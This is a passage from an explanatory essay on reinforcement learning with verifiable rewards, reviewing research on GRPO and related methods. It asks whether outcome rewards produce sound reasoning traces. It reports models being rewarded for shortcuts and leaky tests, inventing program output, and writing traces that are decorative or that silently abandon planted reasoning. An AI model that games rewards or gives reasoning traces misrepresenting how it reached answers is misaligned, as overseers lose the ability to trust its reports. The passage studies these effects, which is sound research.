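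The form of the update determines whether the shortcut also spreads faster. Rad and colleagues show that with a penalty on how far each update moves the model, each method's proportional growth follows its advantage, so the shortcut spreads faster. Without the penalty, this growth also depends on how common the method already is. Their equations then imply that correct reasoning, which starts three times as common as the shortcut, initially grows about 1.6 times as fast.

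In the version without the penalty, correct reasoning can have a positive advantage and still become less common. Suppose 60% of responses use the shortcut, 10% are correct and 30% contain ordinary errors. The incorrect traces succeed about 73% of the time, so α is still greater than β, and correct reasoning has an advantage of about +0.35. But the same equations imply that its share falls, because the much more common shortcut gains probability so quickly. So the theorem is right about the expected advantages, but its further conclusion that correct traces become more common doesn't necessarily hold under every form of the update.

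Once the mean reward passes 0.9, correct reasoning succeeds less often than the average response, so its expected advantage becomes negative and training suppresses it. The incorrect traces, taken together, must then have a success rate above 0.9, because the mean lies between their success rate and α. The theorem's assumption therefore fails at exactly this point.

If the success rates stayed fixed and each method grew in line with its advantage, the mean in the example would reach 0.9 when about 62% of traces used correct reasoning, 33% used the shortcut and 5% contained ordinary errors. The share of traces with correct reasoning would rise steadily until then, doubling from its starting level. After that it would fall, while the shortcut's share continued to rise.

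The success rates might not stay fixed. Wen and colleagues expect α to rise during training as reasoning becomes more reliable, and β to fall as the model loses its spurious habits. If α rose to 1, correct reasoning would earn as much reward as the shortcut, and the reward would no longer favor either. In Rad and colleagues' model without the penalty, the most common of several equally successful methods eventually displaces the rest, so the base model's habits would then determine which method survived.

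The theorem applies to one question at a time, so α could be greater than β on average but smaller on particular questions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied errors that occur in test suites without deliberate corruption. Its results for three families of models agreed with Rad and colleagues' predictions, but the false positives were concentrated in a few tasks. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 training tasks would have removed about half of them. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that, on some hard questions, the reasoning in traces that ended in correct answers remained poor throughout training, according to scores from GPT-5-mini.

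Blind guessing is a less serious problem than the shortcut in the example, because it is rarely right. Wang and colleagues classify 55.95% of the problems in a standard set of mathematics training questions as having answers from a limited range, but a random guess would still be right less than 5% of the time for whole numbers between −10 and 10, and about 0.5% of the time for those between −100 and 100. Guessing earns more reward than reasoning only where reasoning is right even less often, as it might be on a very hard multiple-choice question. However, guessing also earns more than admitting ignorance whenever the admission earns nothing.

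Wang and colleagues also tried giving every correct response the same weight, however rare it was in its group. For a model with half a billion parameters, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.2% with GRPO to 36.6%, though accuracy on one of them, MATH-500, fell by three points. The experiment suggests that how strongly training reinforces each correct response matters, but higher accuracy doesn't show that the model was guessing less.

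### When every answer is right

The second limit on the theorem appears when training has gone well. If all 16 responses to a question pass, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and there is nothing to reinforce. Strictly, the formula divides zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny number to σ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes σ as a measure of disagreement among the sampled answers, largest when they split evenly between right and wrong and zero when they all agree. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, but its advantages are also zero here because it still subtracts the mean from each reward.

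When all 16 responses to a question pass, the model learns nothing more from that question, and any flawed traces among them go uncorrected. The training signal becomes scarce well before accuracy is perfect. If each response has a 95% chance of passing, about 44% of groups of 16 will contain no failures. At 99%, about 85% will contain none.

Wen and colleagues measured how many flawed traces remained at this stage. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems using DAPO, a published recipe based on GRPO. For each question, they recorded the share of correct answers that had correct traces. This share rose during training, as expected from the theorem. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the fully learned questions correctly almost every time, but for the median question in this group, about three in ten correct answers still had flawed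 traces.

This result also suggests that β rose almost to 1 on fully learned questions, although Wen and colleagues had expected it to fall. If the model answers a question correctly 98% of the time and 30% of those correct answers have flawed traces, then about 94% of flawed traces reach the right answer, even if every wrong answer also has a flawed trace. The model may have memorised some answers, or worked them out in a way that its trace didn't accurately describe. Some of the flaws may also have been too minor to affect the answer.

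The assessment of how serious the flaws were depends on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, because checking so many traces by hand would have cost too much. It examined each trace three times, and they checked many of its verdicts themselves, but they describe their reliance on it as a key limitation. They told the judge to report missing steps as well as false ones, so it may have rejected some traces that were merely brief. It could also have been too lenient, since the trained model may have become better at writing traces whose errors this judge couldn't find.

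In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar figure with a different judge. They trained a smaller mathematics model and used Qwen3-32B to look for flawed reasoning. The model's accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed traces stayed at about 30%, so correct answers with sound traces and correct answers with flawed ones both became more common. When the researchers treated the flawed traces as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually scored higher on AIME problems. This suggests that at least some of the flaws mattered, though the researchers warn that many judge models are too critical and object to things like unsimplified fractions.

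*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports that GRPO training with rewards for answers and format raised a model's accuracy on a hard set of logic problems from 46.0% to 91.31%, but the model's traces still frequently contained invalid inferences.

### From training questions to new ones

Wen and colleagues state that their theorem explains how training optimises a model but does not guarantee generalisation. In experiments, they did observe improvement on new problems, including on CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if its trace is correct too. But the theorem would still hold if the model had learned nothing it could use elsewhere, because the advantage depends only on rewards for the training questions. If a remembered answer and a derivation both pass, they have the same advantage, even though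 only the derivation would help with a new question.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that generalisation does occur in a much simpler setting. The model is given the links of two separate chains of points, listed in any order, and must name the point at the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. It is a very small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and it earns reward only for naming the correct endpoint. It begins with a slight tendency to move forward along a chain.

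Several methods can earn nearly full reward on this task. The model could follow the chain directly, or it could wander back and forth until it reached the end by chance. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads it to follow the chain directly from any starting point, including ones further from the end than those it trained on. This requires enough training examples that start near the end. If every example starts far away, the model barely changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

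They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on systems of arithmetic equations. Training only on problems at difficulty level 15 gave 52.9% accuracy on new problems at that level. Training on a mixture of levels 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mixture of levels 1 to 10 still gave 91.6% on the level 15 problems. Training only on very easy problems also failed. In a version where the equations formed a single chain, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as following the natural procedure, which is to trace the chain back and then calculate forwards along it.

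These results show that rewarding answers can produce a method that works on harder problems, but they don't cover cases where a shortcut competes with that method. In the theoretical task, a model that jumps to a distant point is equally likely to finish on either chain, so jumping earns the reward half the time, while following the chain earns it every time. There is also no remembered answer that would earn the reward as often.

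## The same model before and after training

A model's score can rise after training because it solves problems it could never solve before, or because it more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers can't tell which from one attempt at each problem, so they have given base models and trained models hundreds of attempts at each. They have also trained models on rewards unrelated to correctness, to see how much of the improvement comes from rewarding correct answers.

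### Hundreds of attempts

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses has the correct final answer. When k is large, a model gets credit for anything it can do even rarely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, for example, pass@1 is 1% but pass@256 is about 92%. In practice, researchers sample n responses, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

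where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k responses contains no correct one.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to compare base models with versions trained by RLVR. The mathematics tests mostly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, along with Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The paper reports the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

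They also trained a 7B model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

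Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls if training makes the model more reliable on some problems and less likely to solve others even once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 16%, and with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

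The table also shows that most of the improvement in accuracy after the first 150 steps was specific to the training problems, a change that pass@256 doesn't capture. In those first 150 steps, accuracy rose about as much on new problems as on the training problems. In the next 300 steps, it rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on new ones. The model may have been memorising answers by then, although it could also have learned methods that suited only the training problems.

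### Selection among existing paths

Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly selects among reasoning paths the base model already has. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved 19 of those.

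The same final answer can come from different reasoning, so the researchers also looked at the responses themselves. For two AIME problems, they measured the *perplexity* of the trained model's responses under the base model, which is lower when a text is more predictable to that model. The perplexity was about the same as that of the base model's own more predictable responses, so the base model could plausibly have written them. This is weak evidence because it covers only two problems and perplexity is an average over a whole response. A long response could be predictable almost everywhere and still depend on one step that the base model would almost never take.

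Training on another model's responses had a different effect. DeepSeek produced a 7B model by *distillation*, training a Qwen base model on responses from R1. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests it learned methods from R1 that the base model lacked. RLVR can't copy solutions from another model this way because it reinforces only what the model itself has sampled.

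The trained models' responses are also less varied, which makes extra attempts less useful. To test whether this explained the result, Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling more random until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly at large k, but the base model still did better.

### Lucky answers

Wen and colleagues, who proved that GRPO favours correct traces under certain conditions, argue that pass@k overstates a base model's ability because the model may reach the right answer by luck in hundreds of attempts. They therefore also measured CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula but counts a response in c only if both its trace and its answer are correct.

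One of the base model's lucky answers was to an AIME 2024 question about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The model assumed the rhombus was a square, then placed the point where the diagonals cross at (a/2, a/2), although the question put that point at the origin. These mistakes led it to the right answer, 480. Pass@k counts this as a success, although the model ignored conditions that should have determined its answer.

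Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO. On ordinary pass@k, they found, as Yue and colleagues had, that the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared too late to be in the base model's training data.

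The trained model's lead was small or absent on other benchmarks. Given enough attempts, the base model could already solve most of MATH-500 and AMC23 with sound reasoning, perhaps because the problems were easy or it had seen them before. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training problems, which were all mathematical and had whole-number answers, whereas Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers.

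Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about luck and checked some traces by hand. They looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where luck should matter most. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base and trained models each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one correct trace for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer correctly without any working. The base model solved seven of the hardest remaining problems. One was ambiguous because the trace skipped steps, and five of the other six had a correct trace.

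It is hard to say which group is right about how often base models reach correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues read the traces themselves but checked only a few problems, and their AIME check used a 7B model, not a 32B one. Wen and colleagues covered many more traces but used a language model as the judge, which was strict about missing steps and so could have marked down sound but brief solutions from the base model. The two trained models also learned from different problems under different recipes, so one may have gained more than the other.

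Luck is less of a concern in programming, because a guessed program will rarely pass a full set of tests, but results still differ. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up with the trained ones when given enough attempts. Wen and colleagues tested two other trained models, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B, against the distilled model from which both had started. AceReason kept its lead on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and Skywork kept its lead on the one version they tested it on. In mathematics, a related Skywork model had no clear lead over the same distilled model with many attempts, even on CoT-Pass@K. The effect of training on what a model can solve seems to depend on the starting model, the subject and the training recipe.

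### Two stages of training

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, suggest that the length of training matters too. They argue that training first makes a model more likely to use the successful methods it already uses often, which can reduce the range of problems it solves. With enough further training, the model can then shift towards better methods that it rarely used at first.

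Their argument uses the scores, called *logits*, from which a model calculates the probability of each option. In a simplified setting, the expected change in the logit of option v is

E(Δz_v) = η π(v) [(1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u)]

where η is the learning rate, π(v) is the option's current probability, A(v) is its advantage, and the sum covers all the other options u. Since the whole expression is multiplied by π(v), an option that the model rarely samples will hardly change, however good it is.

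Suppose a model uses one method 60% of the time and succeeds with it half the time. It uses a second method 1% of the time and always succeeds, and the remaining 39% of its attempts always fail. The average reward is 0.31, so the second method has a much higher advantage than the first (0.69 compared with 0.19). But the logit of the first method rises about 17 times as fast because the model samples it more often, and the second method loses a little probability at first.

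Later, the common method might account for 98.8% of attempts, the better one for 0.8% and failures for 0.4%. The average reward is now about 0.502, slightly above the common method's success rate of one half. The common method's advantage is therefore negative, so training begins to replace it with the better method. A training run that stops after a few hundred steps may never reach this second stage.

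The second stage works only if the rare method succeeds more often than the common one, so it can't move the model away from a shortcut that always gives the accepted answer. With a finite number of samples, the model might also never try the better method.

Yao and colleagues tried to preserve a model's range during training by using only the updates from responses with below-average rewards. Making a failed response less likely spreads its probability over the alternatives, including rare ones. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way with the base model and with ordinary GRPO. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, pass@256 was 46.7% (14 problems) for both the base model and the GRPO model, and 66.7% (20 problems) for the model trained on negative updates alone. Pass@1 was almost the same for the two trained models, at 9.2% and 9.5%.

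So reinforcement learning need not narrow what a model can solve. But the experiment tests the remedy more than the two stages, and pass@256 counts only final answers. The modified training also made the model's outputs more varied, and more varied guesses will hit the right answer more often. Without checking the traces, we can't tell how many of the six extra problems the model solved by reasoning.

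### Problems the model never solves

GRPO has a more basic difficulty with problems that are too hard. If every response in a group fails, every advantage is zero, just as when every response passes, so the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to solve this with a small amount of teaching. They sampled up to 256 responses to each training problem to measure how hard it was for the model. They then chose ten problems that the model could solve only after many attempts and ten that it could not solve at all, and trained the model on worked solutions from a teacher. Next, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times.

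Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting each model's failures separately. The curriculum models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved in total.

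This is good evidence that training that includes RLVR can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't show that reward alone can do so. The model may have learned the new methods from the teacher's solutions, as in distillation, while reinforcement learning made it use them more reliably. Some of the starting scores were also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 15.2% of MATH-500, although Wen and colleagues had considered the same model good enough to judge AIME solutions. Something in the set-up, such as a limit on response length, may have lowered its scores. If so, some of the improvement could come from learning to cope with the set-up.

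### Why selection could still be progress

Training could make a model more responsive to reasons without creating new reasoning paths. Suppose a base model is asked a question about chairs. In 20% of its responses it works from the number of rows, and in the other 80% it recalls a familiar answer. After training, it works from the number of rows in 90% of its responses. It has no new method, and its pass@256 may be unchanged, but its answers now depend much more often on the information that makes them right.

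People improve in this way too. A student may know how to check whether a proof uses all its assumptions but usually not bother. If practice makes the check a habit, she becomes better at responding to reasons without gaining a new ability. Fischer and Ravizza's account also concerns the mechanism that actually produces an action. If a model uses a sound method once in 256 attempts, we learn little from that about the mechanism behind its usual answers.

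New reasoning paths do not necessarily make a model more responsive to reasons either. A model could discover a shortcut that its base model never used, and it would then solve more problems while its answers depended less on the premises.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right that training only selects, whether it makes a model more responsive to reasons depends on what it selects for. Selection increases responsiveness if it favours sound traces over lucky ones, as Wen and colleagues' theorem predicts it will on average. But if it favours whatever the base model already tends to do, the score could rise just because those tendencies happen to produce correct answers.

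### Rewarding at random

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a case where the base model's habits mattered a great deal. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers. These figures are from the paper's 2026 revision.

The first version, from June 2025, describes several other rewards. In one experiment, Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses that matched wrong answers the model often gave. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 24.1 points. Rewarding any response that put something in the box for the final answer raised it by 13.8 points.

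When rewards are random and most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the unrewarded ones are correct too. GRPO reinforces the rewarded responses and suppresses the unrewarded ones, so the two effects should cancel out on average. Rewarding responses that happen to be correct is therefore unlikely to explain why random rewards help.

They fail to cancel because GRPO limits the size of its updates by *clipping*. A training program may make several updates from one batch of responses. For each word, it divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote the batch. If the permitted range for this ratio is 0.8 to 1.2, the program ignores updates that would raise a word's probability when the ratio is already above 1.2, or lower it when the ratio is already below 0.8.

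These limits affect likely and unlikely words differently. For a word that starts with a probability of 90%, the upper limit is 108%, which it can never reach, so the program never blocks an attempt to raise it. Clipping can only limit decreases, by blocking attempts to lower the probability further once it falls below 72%. A word that starts at 5% has limits of 4% and 6% and can easily cross either one, so clipping restrains it in both directions. Over many updates with random rewards, the model tends to become more confident in what it was already likely to write.

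Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by preventing clipping in three ways. Random rewards reliably improved the model only when clipping was present, although individual runs without it could still rise or fall a good deal by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested other training algorithms with random rewards. Performance stayed flat under two that follow the true gradient of the reward more closely, whereas GRPO and the older PPO could raise or lower it considerably. In a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO also drifted towards the options that were already more likely.

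### Habits from the base model

Becoming more confident in old habits raises a model's accuracy only if those habits are good. Shao and colleagues found one good habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, though it couldn't run the code. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, made up the program's output to 15 decimal places, and then gave the correct answer, 3√13. Its responses were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. After training with random or wrong rewards, more than 90% of its responses contained code.

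Across the various rewards, 58.3% of the model's improvement came from problems on which it had switched from ordinary language to code. Without any training, the researchers also raised the model's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% by making it begin each response with a sentence about solving the problem in Python.

Other families of models had no such habit to strengthen. The Llama models and the base version of OLMo2-7B wrote no code. Another version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its responses, but only 21% of those responses were right, compared with 40% of its responses in ordinary language. Random and wrong rewards generally improved these models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. Making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct begin with the sentence about Python lowered its accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

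True rewards seem to have done more than increase the use of code. With them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also used more code at first, but its use of code later fell as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate. When the researchers rewarded only responses without code, true rewards still improved the model, but the reward for boxing an answer stopped helping. True rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, where random, wrong and other weak rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

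Random rewards can't teach a model which considerations make an answer correct, because they don't depend on the answer. If writing code helps the model keep track of the numbers in a problem, its answers may still depend more on those numbers after training, but only by luck, since the same procedure would have strengthened a bad habit just as readily. This makes random rewards a useful control. If a new training method improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 20 points on MATH-500, we can't attribute the gain to the content of the reward until we know what random rewards would have done. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using such controls and testing on several families of models.

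### Memorised answers

Besides the habit of writing in code, random rewards might strengthen a model's recall of any test problems and answers that appeared in its original training data. Researchers call this overlap *contamination*. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination more likely explains Qwen2.5's gains.

One test for contamination is to give a model the first part of a question and see whether it can complete the question and then answer it. Someone who sees only "A hall has six rows of" can't work out the rest, so a model that often supplies the exact wording has probably seen the question before. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, repeated this test on several models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the later Qwen3-8B showed signs of memorisation on MATH-500, but LLaMA-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not.

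Memorisation alone does not explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B got so many answers wrong before the extra training. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had stored the answers but often failed to retrieve them, and that training with spurious rewards made retrieval more likely. They looked for evidence inside the version of the model that Shao and colleagues had trained with such rewards.

They first measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model. As training with wrong rewards went on, the correct answers to MATH-500 questions became more predictable, but the full text of questions and answers became less so. This is what one would expect if the model were retrieving the answers from memory. In LLaMA and OLMo, both the answers and the full text became less predictable.

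To find where this happened, the researchers used *path patching*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a pattern of activity to the next. The researchers copied the activity at one layer of the trained model into the base model and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed. If copying a layer's activity makes the base model answer correctly, that activity contains information that affects the answer.

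In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, recovery was high through layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. LLaMA showed very little recovery at any layer. In Qwen, recovery was higher when Yan and colleagues copied the activity of the layers' *MLPs*, which are thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge, than when they copied that of the attention heads, which move information between words. A separate analysis found that two components of the MLPs had their largest effect on the model's output at layers 21 and 22. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could also raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening particular units in these layers.

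The last result is the strongest evidence that these units help cause the gains, because the researchers changed the units and observed the effect. The exact location is less certain. Recovery was high in the early layers too, so the case for layers 18 to 20 depends on the drop that follows them and on the separate analysis of the MLPs. The researchers classified a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model may have got some of those questions right by switching to code, which needn't involve remembering any answer.

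As a control, Yan and colleagues used LiveMathBench, a benchmark they considered free of contamination. They found no sign of memorisation there. Accuracy rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards had been correct, wrong or random. They suggest that the model had learned to format its solutions better, or had begun to use abilities it already had.

Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. They agree that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but find that greater predictability alone doesn't improve performance. So memorisation probably explains some of the gains on MATH-500, but perhaps not all the gains from spurious rewards.

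Yan and colleagues' findings concern spurious rewards and the Qwen family, so they don't show that true rewards work by retrieving memorised answers. But they make results on older benchmarks harder to interpret, because both Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues relied heavily on Qwen2.5 models. If a Qwen model solves a MATH-500 problem once in 128 attempts, it may have recalled a memorised answer. The lead that Wen and colleagues report on AIME 2025 is more informative, because the base model could not have seen those problems before its training ended.

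### True rewards and simple heuristics

A model may not learn the right method even when its problems are well defined and its rewards are accurate. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models on two combinatorial problems whose solutions a program can check completely. One was to fit as many activities as possible into a schedule without overlaps. The other was to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the longest series of rising numbers you can get by skipping some numbers and keeping the rest in order. They chose examples with a single best solution, so the correct answer was unambiguous.

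Training improved the models' scores under several reward designs, but often by strengthening superficial heuristics, rules of thumb that work on many examples without solving the general problem. For example, someone looking for the longest increasing subsequence might start with the first number and take each later number that is larger than the last one taken. For 1, 4, 2, 6, this gives 1, 4, 6, which is one of the longest possible. For 5, 1, 8, 2, 3, 9, it gives 5, 8, 9 and misses the longer 1, 2, 3, 9.

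Unlike a memorised answer, the output of a heuristic like this depends on the numbers in the list, and it will often change correctly when they change. But the heuristic ignores which later options each choice rules out, and this partly determines how long a subsequence can be. A model that used it would respond to some of the relevant reasons and overlook others, and a verifier would reward it whenever the overlooked reasons didn't affect the answer.

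## Whether the written reasoning becomes sound and gets used

A trace can be sound without affecting the answer. Suppose a model settles on 42 before it writes anything, then writes that six rows of seven make 42, and answers 42. A trace can also be unsound and still decide the answer, as when a model writes that six rows of seven make 48 and then answers 48. CoT-Pass@K would count the 42 as a success, but it doesn't measure whether the model used its written reasoning. Researchers test that by shortening or altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

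### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how RLVR changes traces. To measure *causal importance*, they cut a trace short at many points and made the model answer at once. At each point k they recorded p_k, the probability the model gave to the answer it had reached with the full trace. They then calculated

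(1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where T is the length of the trace, the sum covers all the cutting points, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. If cutting the trace makes no difference, the score is zero. If the model gives its final answer a probability of 10% throughout the first half of the trace and 90% throughout the second half, the score is about 0.27 (using base-2 logarithms, which make the maximum 1).

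*Sufficiency* is whether a reader can recover the answer from the trace alone. The researchers deleted the answer from the trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The trace counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times. A trace can be clear but wrong, so this doesn't test soundness. The test may also be too strict in some cases, since a reader who hasn't seen the question can't do much with a trace that refers to the question's numbers without repeating them.

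The main experiment trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters separately on each of 40 tasks that it could already do some of the time. The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checks. During training, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so on those tasks the model had more or less chosen its answer before it began to write its reasoning.

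On geometry problems, the model learned to write out slopes, equations of lines and the point where the lines cross. On a task of rotating and cropping grids of numbers, its accuracy improved while its written reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. A Llama model of similar size, trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki, eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the template in its instructions.

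Causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. But 50 points is not a strict threshold. When Yu and colleagues repeated the training on the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, and both measures also rose, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

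They also trained models to answer immediately, with no trace. On the tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as the ones that wrote traces, averaging about five points higher in accuracy. On the other tasks, writing a trace gave an 18-point advantage. So on some tasks the reward improved the model's answers without getting the model to use the reasoning it wrote.

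### Working without writing

A model may not use its written reasoning because the task is easy. Someone who knows that six sevens are 42 doesn't need to write it down, and her answer still depends on the number of rows. A model might likewise keep track of the premises inside its network. If it can rotate new grids correctly without writing anything, its answers must depend on the numbers in those grids. Yu and colleagues suggest that their model learned shortcuts around step-by-step working, but a model can skip the written steps and still respond to what makes the answer correct.

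In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found that traces matter more when a task is harder for the model. They took correct solutions, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the change led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K's school word problems, 22.3% on general knowledge questions, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Because the kind of change differed between these sets, they also tried changing numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of the final answers were wrong.

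These results fit the easy-task explanation, but they come from comparing tasks, not training methods. Jia and Mu also tested a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and found that errors spread less often, which they attribute to reinforcement learning. But that model learned by imitating R1's responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward.

The explanation also doesn't fit all of Yu and colleagues' tasks, because some were not easy for the model. On eight tasks they selected because causal importance and sufficiency had both ended near zero, accuracy under ordinary RLVR levelled off at about 30%. They then trained the model on worked traces from OpenAI's o3-mini before repeating the reinforcement learning, leaving out the final answers so that it learned only how to write the reasoning. With 64 worked traces per task, causal importance ended at around 0.4 instead of 0.05,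 and sufficiency reached about 0.65. Accuracy also rose to between roughly 50% and 63% in the runs with more worked traces. The model could therefore benefit from written reasoning on these tasks, but reward alone had not led it to write reasoning that helped.

The largest model Yu and colleagues tested had 7 billion parameters, which limits what we can infer from these results. A larger model can probably do more without writing out its reasoning, which would make its traces less important on any given task. But developers also train larger models on much harder problems, where even a very capable model may need to write out its reasoning.

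### Planted errors and scrambled traces

Following a trace isn't always a good sign. If someone inserts a false step that contradicts the question, a model that follows that step is using its trace but no longer responding to the question's premises. Ideally, the model would point out the false step and go back to the question.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, planted flawed reasoning at the start of models' traces. To count as faithful, a model had to change the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer in response, and it could not switch from one conclusion to another without explaining why. They compared versions of two model families, MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B, from different stages of training:

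| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised training only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered faithfulness by more than ten points in both families. But applying reinforcement learning directly to the MiMo base model left its score almost unchanged, at 58.7%, so it is hard to attribute the drop to the reward alone.

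The definition also penalises some good behaviour. A model that identifies the planted flaw, rejects it and keeps its original answer counts as unfaithful, because the flaw changed neither its conclusion nor its answer. Most of the failures were different, though. Models often moved away from the planted reasoning without saying that anything was wrong with it. Such a trace would mislead a reader about how the model reached its answer, even if the answer depended on the right premises.

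Traces can also be useful without being valid. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial word problems for which a program can check every step. They trained very small models on valid traces, without reinforcement learning. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in the training data, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. They also trained a model on slightly scrambled traces. None of its traces passed the checks, but it answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on valid traces.

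A verifier that checks only answers would reward these scrambled traces as readily as valid ones. The experiment shows that we can't infer that a trace is a valid derivation just because writing it helps. It doesn't show that reward would produce scrambled traces, and Puduppully and colleagues point out that a model may do useful reasoning internally while writing an invalid trace.

### Hints that traces leave out

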